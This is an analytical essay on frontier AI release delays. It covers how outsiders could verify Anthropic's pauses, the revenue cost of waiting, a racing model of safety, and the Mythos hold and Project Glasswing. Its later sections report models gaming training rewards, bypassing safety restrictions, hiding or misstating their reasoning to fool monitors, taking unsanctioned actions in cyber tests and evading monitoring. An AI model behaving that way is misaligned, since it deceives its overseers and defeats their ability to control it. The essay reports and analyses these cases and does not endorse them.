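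Other readers replied that faking a delay would not be worth the risk. One thought an employee would expose it. Another expected Amodei to protect his reputation for honesty unless superintelligence was only months away, because he would gain very little from six weeks of pretending. These are good arguments against an outright lie, but they are weaker against the possibility Archimedes raised, which may not involve a lie. If the November date was only ever tentative, some employees could sincerely call the change a delay while others called it ordinary planning.

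Anthropic has described work that fits its explanation. Business Today reports that the company has set up restricted computing environments for its most sensitive weights, fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and begun to replace outside software with its own. It had already moved dozens of people from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (the running of finished models) to security, alignment and monitoring, and it is now moving well over 100. Thousands of employees would know if this were untrue, so the account is good evidence that Anthropic is using the time as it says. It doesn't show that pretraining would otherwise have begun in November, because a company can improve its security during a gap it had always planned.

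Tech Trenches quotes Amodei's warning against trusting "self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". He was arguing for a law, but the warning applies equally to a company's word about the start date of a training run. His best answer to the complaint is his commitment to give outsiders access.

A developer could also help outsiders verify a delay cheaply, without having any of them work inside the company. Every few months, it could lodge its training and release calendar under seal with an outside body, then unseal the relevant part if it later claimed a delay. Medical researchers similarly register a trial's plan before they know its results. This would prevent the developer from choosing the dates afterwards, though the calendar could still contain dates that nobody took seriously.

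### What evaluators inside a company could confirm

In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators. Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development* describes them as permanent third-party reviewers with access to relevant tools and the company's internal risk assessments. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

With that access, an evaluator could settle most of the uncertainty about Anthropic's release pause. The evaluator could list the company's finished but unreleased models, which would also help with the counting problem that cancelled and unreleased models create. Records of computing use would show when training ended and whether the chips stood idle or went to other work. Planning documents that predate the safety concern would give the original launch date. Test results would show whether a misuse classifier was really failing,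 and whether it had improved by the time the hold ended.

Motive would be harder to verify. An evaluator who read the internal messages might find that executives raised both misuse and the cost of serving the model in the same meeting. Even with full access, the evaluator couldn't be certain what the executives would have done if they had only one of those worries, though someone who attended the meeting could make a much better guess than a newspaper reader.

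thezvi writes that the promise "has not entirely survived contact with reality". Developers are letting evaluators in, but without the full access of an employee. He says the companies have intellectual property to protect, which makes complete openness expensive and annoying even for a developer with nothing else to hide. That is a reasonable excuse, but the records that would prove a delay, such as a launch calendar, are among the most commercially sensitive because rivals would like to see them.

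METR's 2026 review of Anthropic gives some idea of what outsiders can learn. Tech Trenches writes that METR spent from 12 August to 29 October inside the company, studying how quickly Anthropic was improving its models, and reported on 5 November. METR estimated that the models' ability at well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. About 80% of the speed-up probably came from Anthropic's own use of AI, mostly to assist researchers rather than replace them.

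Nobody could have worked this out from press releases. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to Tech Trenches, and METR called the evidence from staff very hard to interpret. Readers of the published report therefore have to trust METR's judgment about material they can't see. Readers of a report on a delay would probably have to trust the reviewer in the same way, but that is still much better than having to trust the developer.

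The review also doesn't confirm the pretraining delay. METR set out to measure speed, and it finished on 29 October, before the training run's original start date in November. Its researchers might have seen a plan for the run, but they couldn't have seen whether it started on time.

A two-week wait at Anthropic could show whether embedded evaluators can verify a delay. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, the company won't use it for research meant to make future models more capable, although safety and security work can continue. Tech Trenches objects that Amodei doesn't say whether anyone will check the 14 days, record which jobs used the new model or publish the record. An evaluator with the job logs could do all of this. If Anthropic can't arrange for outsiders to confirm a two-week wait on its own computers, a claim that it waited six months will be harder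 to accept.

### A checklist for a neutral judge

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) in September that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" and not just ad hoc decisions to slow down. A delay is predictable if the developer says in advance what would end it. Anthropic did something similar internally in August, when it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and, as Axios reported, set security exit criteria for each team. Publishing similar criteria for a model would make a delay far easier to judge.

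Someone settling a bet or a forecasting question about a six-month safety delay could ask six questions. The table applies them to the Mythos hold, a clear case, and to Anthropic's release pause, a doubtful one.

| Question | Claude Mythos | Release pause disclosed on 30 November |
|---|---|---|
| Which model did the developer hold back, and was it a flagship? | Mythos Preview, Anthropic's best model | Models without public names in the press accounts, so uncertain |
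| What dated evidence shows when customers could otherwise have had it? | Internal use from 24 February and published test results on 7 April | A dated record that a paused model was ready would settle this |
| Did the developer give a safety reason before the hold ended? | Yes, on 7 April | Yes, by 30 November |
| Did it say what would end the hold? | Yes, safeguards that block the most dangerous outputs | Partly, since "better classifiers" could mean almost anything |
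| What can outsiders confirm? | Partners used the model, and government testers attacked the new safeguards | An embedded evaluator could confirm the models, dates and tests |
| Did six months pass before customers got the model or an equally good successor? | No, 128 days at the very most | Too early to say |

A judge can rule with some confidence that the Mythos hold does not qualify, because it was shorter than six months on any choice of dates. Doubts about Anthropic's motives or its supply of chips do not affect that ruling.

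The verdict on the release pause should stay open while the pause is running. If the pause ends and Anthropic still hasn't provided the dates, the verdict should be "not established", which is different from a finding that no delay took place. If Anthropic releases a model in June 2027 and says for the first time that it had been ready since November, that would be a later claim, the weakest evidence on the list. The claim would be much stronger if Anthropic had named the model in December, or if an evaluator had recorded at the time that it was finished. Both are still possible while the pause is running.

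## What a six-month delay costs the developer

A developer that delays a flagship model loses the sales it would have made in the meantime and may also fall behind a rival. The size of the loss depends mostly on how long the delay is compared with how long the model would stay ahead of every rival's if it were released immediately.

### A simple estimate

Suppose a new flagship earns *a* dollars a week more than its predecessor while it is the best model on the market, and *b* dollars a week more after a rival overtakes it. Customers pay most for the best model, so *a* is larger than *b*. Suppose also that the rival releases its model on the same day whether or not the developer waits.

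If the delay is shorter than the lead, every week of waiting is a week that the developer would have spent in front:

loss = *a* × D.

The model then goes on sale with L − D weeks of its lead left. If the delay is longer than the lead, the developer loses the whole lead and some ordinary weeks after it:

loss = *a* × L + *b* × (D − L).

Developers don't publish their revenue by model, so the amounts in this example are invented. Let *a* be $300 million, *b* $100 million and L 15 weeks. A 13-week delay costs $3.9 billion and leaves the developer two weeks ahead. A 26-week delay costs $5.6 billion and eliminates its lead. The second 13 weeks cost less than half as much as the first because little of the lead remains by then. The pressure to release is therefore greatest in the first weeks after a model is ready, when the developer also knows least about it.

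A longer lead makes waiting more expensive. If L were only seven weeks, the same 26-week delay would cost $4 billion.

The estimate is probably too low in some respects. It assumes that customers who switch to a rival during the delay will return, although a company that has rebuilt its software around another model may stay there. It also assumes steady sales of the older model. But releasing an equally good successor would end the hold, as defined earlier, so the developer would have to rely on the older model for six months while rivals improved. If the hold also slows research, every later flagship will be late too, and the developer will lose revenue on each one.

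In another respect the estimate may be far too high, because it assumes the developer has enough chips to serve everyone who wants the new model.

### How long a lead lasts

A model usually leads Epoch AI's capabilities index for about seven weeks, roughly a quarter of a six-month delay. GPT-4 led for 352 days, but none of the 17 models that have led since then stayed on top for 100 days.

These figures understate commercial leads, because in them a lead also ends when a developer beats its own model, as OpenAI did when o1 replaced o1-mini. Revenue depends on when another developer catches up. One can work out that date from the scores that Epoch AI published with data from 1 September 2026. They include 13 record-setting "reasoning" models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. The table shows five of them.

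| Model | Days until the next record | Days until a rival scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| o3 (OpenAI) | 55 | 216 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 61 | 103 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 23 | 23 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | 49 | 96 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 47 | 47 |

For all 13 models, the median time until a rival scored higher was about 15 weeks, twice the usual figure but still well short of six months. Of the 12 that a rival had overtaken by September, only o3 lasted more than six months, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came within 0.2 points of it after five and a half.

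Leads can also be much shorter. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, and eight days later OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which has the same score on Epoch AI's index, according to Zvi, in *AI #195*. (Astra was three points behind on the Artificial Analysis index.)

GPT-4 is the only model that could easily have been delayed. If OpenAI had delayed it by the further six months its forecasters considered, it would have come out in September 2023 and still led for about five and a half months, assuming its rivals' release dates stayed the same.

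Since September 2024, the top score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year, or 7 points in six months. At that pace, a developer that wants to wait six months and still be in front needs to start about 7 points ahead of its nearest rival.

To delay a flagship model by six months without falling behind, a developer would need a lead over OpenAI or Google almost as large as the lead those companies have over developers of open-weight models. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 points since January.

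Epoch AI also put the open-weight gap at four months, although 8 points is nearly seven months of progress at 14 points a year. The figures may differ because the top score rises in jumps, so closed models can have first reached a given level more recently than the average pace implies. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, put its own V4 model three to six months behind the leaders, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). The gap is wider for hacking, at six to seven months as of October, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. After a six-month delay, some customers could therefore download an open-weight model roughly as good as the one they had been waiting for.

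### A model released six months late

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026. Epoch AI's index shifts slightly as new tests come in, so the model scored 155.6 in the June data and 155.0 in the September data. The leader on the release date was OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, at 156.2 in the September data, so the two were level within the margin of error.

If Anthropic had held Opus 4.6 until 5 August, it would have launched nearly 7 points behind the best rival model, GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 161.7. The top score by then was 162.5, about 7 points above Opus 4.6, but Anthropic's own Claude Fable 5 had set it. GPT-5.5 Pro is the fairer comparison because Anthropic couldn't have sold Fable 5 during a genuine six-month hold.

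Opus 4.6 tied for first place in February, but in August it would also have been behind two Chinese models, Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max at 156.4 and Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 at 157.3.

In practice Anthropic would probably have dropped the model. It released Opus 4.7 ten weeks after Opus 4.6, and Opus 4.8 six weeks after that. If a safety problem affects only one model, the developer can fix it in the next one and lose only a few weeks. A delay hurts the developer much more when the problem affects every new model, for example because its misuse classifiers aren't good enough for anything more capable.

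A developer that is far enough ahead can delay a release and still lead, as Anthropic did after holding Mythos for up to four months. Fable 5, which it released in June, scored 0.8 points more than GPT-5.5 Pro. Epoch AI has no score for Mythos, so its earlier lead is uncertain. If Mythos was already as capable as Fable 5 on 7 April, it was 3.9 points ahead of the best rival, GPT-5.4 Pro, which is more than three months of progress at the usual pace. OpenAI closed most of that gap 16 days later by releasing GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro, and Transformer reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found GPT-5.5 almost as good as Mythos at carrying out a cyberattack. Amodei's claim that Anthropic gave up much of a several-month lead is therefore plausible.

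### Revenue that grows quickly

Delay is especially costly for a company whose sales are growing fast, because six months covers a large part of all the revenue it has ever had. Anthropic's figures show how fast that can be:

| Period | Anthropic's revenue | Status of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | About $1 billion a year | Annual rate, unaudited |
| September 2025 | More than $5 billion a year | Annual rate, unaudited |
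| January to June 2026 | $16.3 billion | From the share-sale filing; half-year accounts are usually unaudited |
| July to September 2026 | About $16.9 billion | Nine-month total minus the first half; probably unaudited |

The 2025 rates come from Cumhuriyet's *Yapay zeka şirketi Anthropic'in değeri 183 milyar dolara çıktı*, a Turkish news report. Mint's *Anthropic to join Nasdaq 100* (2026) gives the nine-month total, $33.24 billion.

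Anthropic's revenue was $16.9 billion in the third quarter, twice the roughly $8.2 billion it would have been if monthly revenue had stayed at the first-half average. The difference of almost $9 billion is a high estimate of what three months without new models would have cost, because some of the growth surely came from new customers for models already on sale.

New models seem to account for a good part of Anthropic's growth. Mint credits the recent Claude models with helping to drive it, and Zvi noted in *AI #192* that growth picked up again after Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic's warning to investors about its safety measures also covered lost revenue.

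### The race to be first

So far, the worst outcome for a slow developer is lower sales. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) studied a harsher situation in which several teams compete to build the first extremely powerful AI and only first place counts.

Each team has a level of skill, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Safety slows a team down, so its score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. When *µ* is large, skill determines who wins, and a team gains very little by choosing less safety.

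A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the hostility between the teams. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins. If *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

#### Two developers

Two developers with *µ* = 1 and *e* = 1, neither of which knows its own skill or the other's, would each win half the time if both chose complete safety. There would never be a disaster, so each would have an expected value of 0.5.

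Now one of them cuts its safety to 0.9. It wins 59.5% of the time and succeeds in 90% of those cases, so its expected value rises from 0.5 to 0.536. The other developer has the same incentive, and they keep undercutting each other until both reach a safety level of 0.5. A further cut to 0.4 would yield only 0.238, compared with 0.25 for staying at 0.5, so neither cuts further. Each developer's expected value is now half what it was at the beginning, and half of all races end in disaster.

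The stopping point follows from a simple comparison. When a team cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. The price is an extra risk of *ε* whenever the team would have won anyway, which happens in one race out of *n* if there are *n* teams. The gain and the price are equal when

*s* = *µ* / (*e* × *n*),

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1.

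Armstrong and colleagues then ask what happens when teams know more. A team that knows only its own skill takes more precautions the more skilled it is. If everyone's skill is public, the most skilled team always wins, but it must move fast enough that the runner-up has no reason to gamble. Its safety level is its margin of skill divided by *e*, the hostility between teams. With a margin of 0.3 and complete hostility (*e* = 1), the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3. If hostility falls by half, it chooses 0.6. This part of the theory is closest to a release delay, because the leader is using its lead to take more precautions.

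With *µ* still at 1, the formulas give the following chances of disaster:

| Teams and hostility | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows its own skill | Everyone knows everyone's skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Less hostility always lowers the risk, and more teams usually raise it. (Extra teams can lower the risk if each knows only its own skill and skill matters much more than corner-cutting, because the winner is then unlikely to be a weak team taking chances.)

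Surprisingly, the risk is lowest when teams don't know anyone's skill, including their own, because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble and one that knows it is barely ahead has a reason to hurry. But AI companies already know a lot about their own models, so only the last two columns are realistic. In this example, making everyone's skill public doesn't raise the risk, and it lowers the risk when hostility is moderate. When skill counts for more, though, public knowledge can be more dangerous than teams knowing only their own skill.

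#### Where the theory fits badly

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have repeatedly taken first place from one another since 2024, and those that lost it have kept most of their customers and tried again a few weeks later. A company that expects to compete again next quarter has much less reason to risk everything on this one. It can also see whether its rivals are being careful and respond, whereas the teams in the theory choose only once.

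Armstrong and colleagues also consider only the winner's precautions, but a model in third place can still help someone carry out a cyberattack. They treat safety purely as a handicap, although some safety work also improves the product, as it did with GPT-4.

A release delay isn't quite the same as choosing a higher *s*, either. The developer in the theory slows its work on the AI itself. A real developer can withhold a finished model from customers and keep building the next one at full speed, so it gives up money but perhaps very little of its position in the race.

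The theory would fit better if one company were close to an AI that could rapidly improve itself and outpace every competitor. The first company to build it might then stay ahead permanently, and the revenue estimate would badly understate what a company would lose by waiting. Amodei seems to have something like this in mind when he writes that authoritarian states must not build AI first.

### The share price on 30 November

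Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9% on the day it disclosed its pauses, closing at $106.45, according to the Associated Press report on WPXI. This suggests that investors did not consider delay ruinous. In *Anthropic’s Pause is the Most Expensive Alarm in Corporate History [Fiction]*, a short story from that spring, analysts predicted a fall of 50% to 70%, though in response to a much more drastic halt.

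But some funds had to buy the shares that day whatever they thought of the delay. MSCI, whose share indexes many investment funds copy, added Anthropic to its global indexes at the close of trading on 30 November, as Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic To Join MSCI Large Cap And FTSE Global Indexes* had reported in advance. Anthropic had sold only about 980 million shares in its public offering, worth some $104 billion at that day's price, so these forced purchases could have moved the price a good deal.

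The timing of the rise within the day is slight evidence about its cause. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the shares were up about 7% when the market opened, soon after the essay came out. Index funds usually buy near the close, which suggests they caused more of the later rise than of the first 7%. Traders who knew about the index change could still have bought early to sell to the funds.

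The shares were also already recovering. *Anthropic-Aktie vor dem Sprung in den NASDAQ 100* (2026), a German market report, gives a low of $73.85 on 25 November, and the shares had risen 24% from that low by the last close before the essay. Nolan mentions weekend rumours that Anthropic had found a way to use AI to break encryption, which may have excited some investors and alarmed others. Anthropic had already disclosed a training delay in its October filing.

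Joining an index doesn't guarantee a rise: SpaceX fell by nearly 7% on the day it entered the Nasdaq 100, according to The Standard's *Anthropic secures Nasdaq 100 spot after volatile post-IPO ride* (2026). The index change therefore doesn't fully explain Anthropic's gain, but it does make the gain useless as evidence that investors like delays. Investors probably weren't very worried by a short delay, but nobody knows how they would react to a six-month one.

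Whether a delay would ruin a developer depends more on its cash than on its share price. Anthropic raised about $107 billion in November from the public offering and a private sale of shares. It could survive a loss of $5 billion or $10 billion, but the loss would hurt, particularly as Mint notes that the company has large commitments to pay for computing power over several years. A developer with the same bills and less cash would be in more danger.

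### What the developer keeps while it waits

A developer can keep using a model it hasn't released. Tech Trenches reports that, by Anthropic's own measure, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. If a withheld model does that kind of work, it helps keep the next model on schedule, and the developer may end the hold with a better model than the one it withheld. Amodei has proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model may help build its successor. Such a rule would remove this benefit for up to half of a six-month hold.

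The developer also keeps the chips that customers would have used to run the new model. It can use them to serve people who are waiting for an older model, or to train the next one. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that demand for AI output is growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. Being able to reuse the chips lowers both *a* and *b* in the estimate above. A delay might cost a developer very little if it is very short of chips, as Anthropic probably was in spring 2026.

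Some customers care more about reliability than about having the newest model. The programmer behind Tech Trenches switched from Opus 4.6 back to Opus 4.5 because the newer model stopped following instructions, and avoided the latest version for most of the year. Zvi, in *AI #197*, calls GPT-6.2 Astra the latest frontier model but found it a step backwards in many practical ways and still mostly uses Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic's sales figures suggest that most customers want new models, and they are stronger evidence than the choices of two heavy users. But those choices show that a rival with a higher-scoring model won't take every customer, and that a developer may lose less by fixing a faulty model than by selling it on time.

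Amodei also says that many recruits joined Anthropic because of a responsible practice, and that rivals became more interested in the practice once candidates gave it as their reason for turning them down. He has an obvious interest in saying this, but skilled researchers are scarce enough that even a small effect on recruitment would be valuable. He admits that a company has more of this influence when it is in the lead, so a long delay could weaken the influence it was meant to gain.

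### When rivals wait too

A developer loses much less from a delay if other developers slow down too. If the top score rose by 7 points a year instead of 14, a six-month delay would put a developer 3.5 points behind instead of 7. If every leading developer delayed its next flagship for the same six months, none would lose its place, and each would lose only the extra revenue that a better model would have brought in.

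A Fudan University summary gives the usual argument against pausing alone, which is that the laboratory will fall behind its competitors technically and commercially without making the world much safer. Fortune reported that some Anthropic executives and many of its employees signed a letter in 2026 calling for more coordination on the pace of AI development, so they seem to agree at least in part.

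Even if the leading American companies all waited together, they could lose ground to other developers. Amodei puts them no more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models in most cases, and Epoch AI's figures for open-weight models imply a gap of four to seven months. By the end of a joint six-month delay, the best open-weight models might be as good as anything that Anthropic, Google or OpenAI had on sale. But they might take longer to catch up, since their developers would have no newer models to use for distillation.

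## Whether holding back a release reduces risk

Delaying a model's release reduces risk only if something changes during the delay. Otherwise, people who would use the model to attack hospitals in June will do the same in December. The case for withholding a model therefore depends on three premises: outsiders would do serious harm with it now, the wait gives defenders or the developer's own safeguards time to catch up, and no rival will release an equally capable model first. The Mythos hold, which lasted 63 days from Anthropic's announcement in April 2026, is the best test of all three.

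### The danger from outsiders

In April, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Few people can find and exploit such flaws themselves, but a model on general sale would let anyone do it.

The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, calls it "just not true" that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. If attackers could already buy something as good, withholding Mythos protected nobody. But Anthropic's 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time. Finding flaws is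 also only part of an attack. Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-step attacks, so it could have been unusually useful to attackers even if Schneier is right about finding flaws.

Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells data about software flaws, doubts that the flaws Anthropic found are much use to attackers. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), he counts 442 that were publicly catalogued, of which attackers had exploited two. But Anthropic gives software makers time to fix a flaw before it publishes the details, so the number exploited would also be low if that process worked. The count also leaves out whatever attackers would have found by running the model themselves, which is the danger the hold was meant to prevent.

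### What Project Glasswing achieved

Anthropic's partners in Project Glasswing included Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and Google, a direct rival. Anthropic offered participants up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to groups that maintain open-source software. It later extended the project to 150 organisations, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 150 organizations in more than 15 countries*.

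The partners searched their own software, and Anthropic searched open-source projects:

| Search | Flaws found | Who checked them | Fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partners, to 22 May | More than 10,000 rated high or critical | The partners | No total given |
| Partners, April to July | At least 129,000 of all severities | The partners, 33 of which reported figures | More than 9,300 patches by October, counting those for Anthropic's own finds |
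| Open source, to 22 May | 23,019 candidates, of which the model rated 6,202 high or critical | Mostly outside firms, which checked 1,752 of the serious ones and found 1,587 real | 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported |
| Open source, to 2 November | 37,966 candidates | Outside firms, which checked 6,376 and found 6,009 real | 629 of the 5,087 that Anthropic had reported |

The 129,000 figure comes from a survey of a limited number of partners, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*, and Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times higher. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* (2026) gives the number of organisations and patches. Nobody outside the project can check the partners' totals. The survey period also runs well past the end of the hold in June.

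The open-source figures are easier to check. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any crash or suspected flaw that Claude reports, before anyone has looked at it. Six security firms engaged by Anthropic then try to reproduce some of the candidates. Anthropic (2026) notes on the dashboard that the counts cover all its Claude models, so not every finding can be attributed to Mythos.

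Garrity says Anthropic's almost 38,000 findings have led to only 217 fixes, which he calls "a staggering failure". Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Glasswing* why Garrity's count is so much lower than Anthropic's 629. Garrity counts the entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public list, whereas Anthropic also counts flaws that maintainers (the people who look after a program) have fixed but that aren't marked that way. The larger number is the better measure of safety, because a fix protects users whether or not the list records it. By that count, fixes rose by about 208 between early September and early November, compared with 15 by Garrity's.

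Garrity's other criticisms are more convincing. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compares severity ratings for flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had assessed. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that severe. Nearly two-thirds of the reports Anthropic had sent maintainers by November went out without an outside check. The developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports and confirmed only six, all of low severity.

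#### How much of the benefit needed the hold

Anthropic could have given its partners the same access and free use while selling Mythos to everyone else. The partners would have found much the same flaws, but attackers would have been using Mythos to search for them too. Withholding the model from everyone else reduced risk only where a software maker fixed a flaw before attackers had a comparable tool.

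The hold helped Firefox because Mozilla could fix its own code quickly. It did much less for other open-source software. When Anthropic published its update, less than three weeks before the hold ended, maintainers had fixed only 75 of the 530 serious flaws it had reported. Some had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write fixes.

Businesses also used Claude Opus 4.7, which was already on general sale, to fix more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Those flaws may have been easier, but the comparison suggests that who has to do the repairs matters more than which model finds the flaw.

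A longer hold would have helped somewhat. By convention, researchers publish a flaw 90 days after discovering it, or about 45 days after a fix if the fix comes sooner, so that users have time to update. Disclosure can therefore take up to about 135 days, more than twice the length of the hold. A six-month hold would have left enough time to complete disclosure for flaws found in roughly the first seven weeks.

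But even a six-month delay wouldn't clear the backlog. At the autumn's rate of 208 fixes in eight weeks, maintainers would need more than three years to deal with the 4,458 reports still unfixed in November, though many of those may be mistaken or trivial. In a joint report cited by CyberScoop, three security organisations said defenders were "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term. Attackers may also find some of the unfixed flaws independently. Garrity identified 18 flaws that someone had fixed before Anthropic reported them, so other people were finding the same ones.

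Safeguards can catch up faster than patches because the developer controls the work. Anthropic wrote in its May update that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such models. It repeated this when it expanded Glasswing, shortly before it launched Fable 5 with classifiers it considered good enough. The speed of that change is a reason to want outside tests, though Anthropic did have some. If the classifiers work, they matter more than the patches because they protect software that nobody has fixed yet.

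### Rivals with an equal model

Anthropic expected that many companies would soon develop models as capable as Mythos. If the case for withholding Mythos depends on no rival selling a comparable model, that case failed after 16 days, when OpenAI released GPT-5.5.

A rival's model with good safeguards is much less useful to an attacker than one without them, so the more important date is when the first equally capable model becomes available without effective safeguards. This will probably be an open-weight model, since anyone who downloads one can try to remove its protections. Epoch AI puts open-weight models six to seven months behind the leaders in hacking. If the same gap applies to Mythos, a delay that began in April would have lost most of its value by October or November.

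A hold of this kind is therefore useful for about six months at most. In that time a developer can build better classifiers and help large software companies fix their code, but it can't hold the model back until volunteers have repaired everything.

### Risks that remain inside the company

The main argument against relying on a release hold is that the developer can keep using the model, including to build a stronger one. In August 2026, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reported that Anthropic didn't plan to release an internal model that appeared more powerful than Mythos. Model 2 would count as a held flagship only if Anthropic had intended to sell it. Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", but it was not slowing development broadly. It later promised to wait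 14 days before using a new frontier model for some kinds of research, which would delay a successor only slightly.

Unreleased models also took part in the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, which delaying general release could not have prevented. A developer has to run a model to find out whether it is safe, and some of the danger comes from running it. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) quotes a source who said the intrusion had changed how AI companies think about building larger models safely. It also reports that Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cyber tests.

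Holding back a release also makes the model harder for outsiders to study. Limited access reduces this problem, but the developer chooses who takes part. Anthropic's partners and government testers learned a lot about Mythos this way. Schneier objects that Anthropic withheld the details of its results and asked people to trust it. Anthropic does publish a digital fingerprint of each flaw it has reported or plans to report, so outsiders can later check that it hasn't changed the details. This makes its list of flaws more credible but doesn't help anyone study how the model behaves.

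Delaying releases may leave the public with weaker models than companies have in private. Axios' *We've been warned* (April 2026) observed that AI companies were becoming less transparent as their models grew more powerful. Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power* calls the ability to decide who gets frontier models "a new form of power", but acknowledges that forcing a company to sell to its competitors would also have drawbacks. A company that holds back a model for safety is using this power. That may be justified for a few months while a classifier improves, but the justification weakens the longer the company benefits from a model that nobody else can use or inspect.

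### The staff who doubt that some models can be released

On 24 November 2026, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be released safely. More than two dozen unnamed people familiar with the internal debates described to Axios models that were far more capable than anything on sale and difficult, perhaps impossible, to control in internal tests.

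The sources gave two reasons. The first is that more capable models get better at obtaining rewards in training without doing what the developer wanted, sometimes by bypassing safety restrictions. The second is that researchers have relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch this behaviour, but the most advanced models reportedly leave out some of their reasoning or give an innocent-looking explanation that doesn't match what they did. One researcher expected models smarter than people to "be able to trick us successfully".

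Some staff think these problems can be fixed, while others want their companies to stop training new models. A third option is to use future frontier models only inside the company. Business Today describes a variation in which outsiders would get some of the benefits through narrower products for business, science and mathematics. Mills describes what may be early examples. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped with hundreds of other proofs. Mathematicians can check a proof without access to the model, which is not true of most advice or computer code.

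Keeping a model inside the company would stop customers from misusing it. But it does little to address the worry that nobody can control the model. If the model can fool the people monitoring it, its developer can't be sure that internal use is safe either. Anthropic's spokesperson also replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The company said its responsibility began in training, and that it might slow down or hold back even if that hurt its own interests. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

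It is hard to know how widely staff share these fears, because two dozen people are a small fraction of the workforce at two large companies, some of the sources work elsewhere, and worried employees are more likely to talk to a reporter. Neither company has formally decided to stop releasing or developing models, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026).

Anthropic disclosed its release pause six days later, which supports the claim that it had models it didn't consider ready for the public. But the company said it was waiting for better ways to detect and prevent misuse, a more manageable problem than a model nobody can control. The pause therefore doesn't confirm the most alarming part of the report.

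### The case for gradual release

OpenAI has long argued that releasing models gradually is itself a safety measure. Ordinary use reveals faults that tests miss, and if each model is only a little more capable than the last, those faults should be small enough to fix before the next release. Gradual releases also give people and governments time to adapt, whereas after a long delay the changes arrive all at once. On Epoch AI's index, a six-month gap between releases means a jump of about 7 points, compared with about 2 points per release when models come out every seven weeks.

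This argument is strongest for faults that first appear in minor ways. It is much weaker if the first serious failure could be catastrophic, or if the developer can't withdraw the model. It also suits a company that makes money from frequent releases, although that doesn't make it wrong.

When OpenAI slowed its work on GPT-6 Astra in August, Altman wrote that the company had "always said" it would act if capabilities outpaced safety and alignment, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI then announced a broad release but at first limited Astra's most powerful hacking abilities to trusted testers, Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports. Anthropic had similarly released Mythos and Fable 5 gradually, by group of users.

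But Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reports that Astra was also better at avoiding monitoring. A developer can learn from public use only if it can see what the model is doing, so gradual release is a less useful safety measure when models are harder to monitor.

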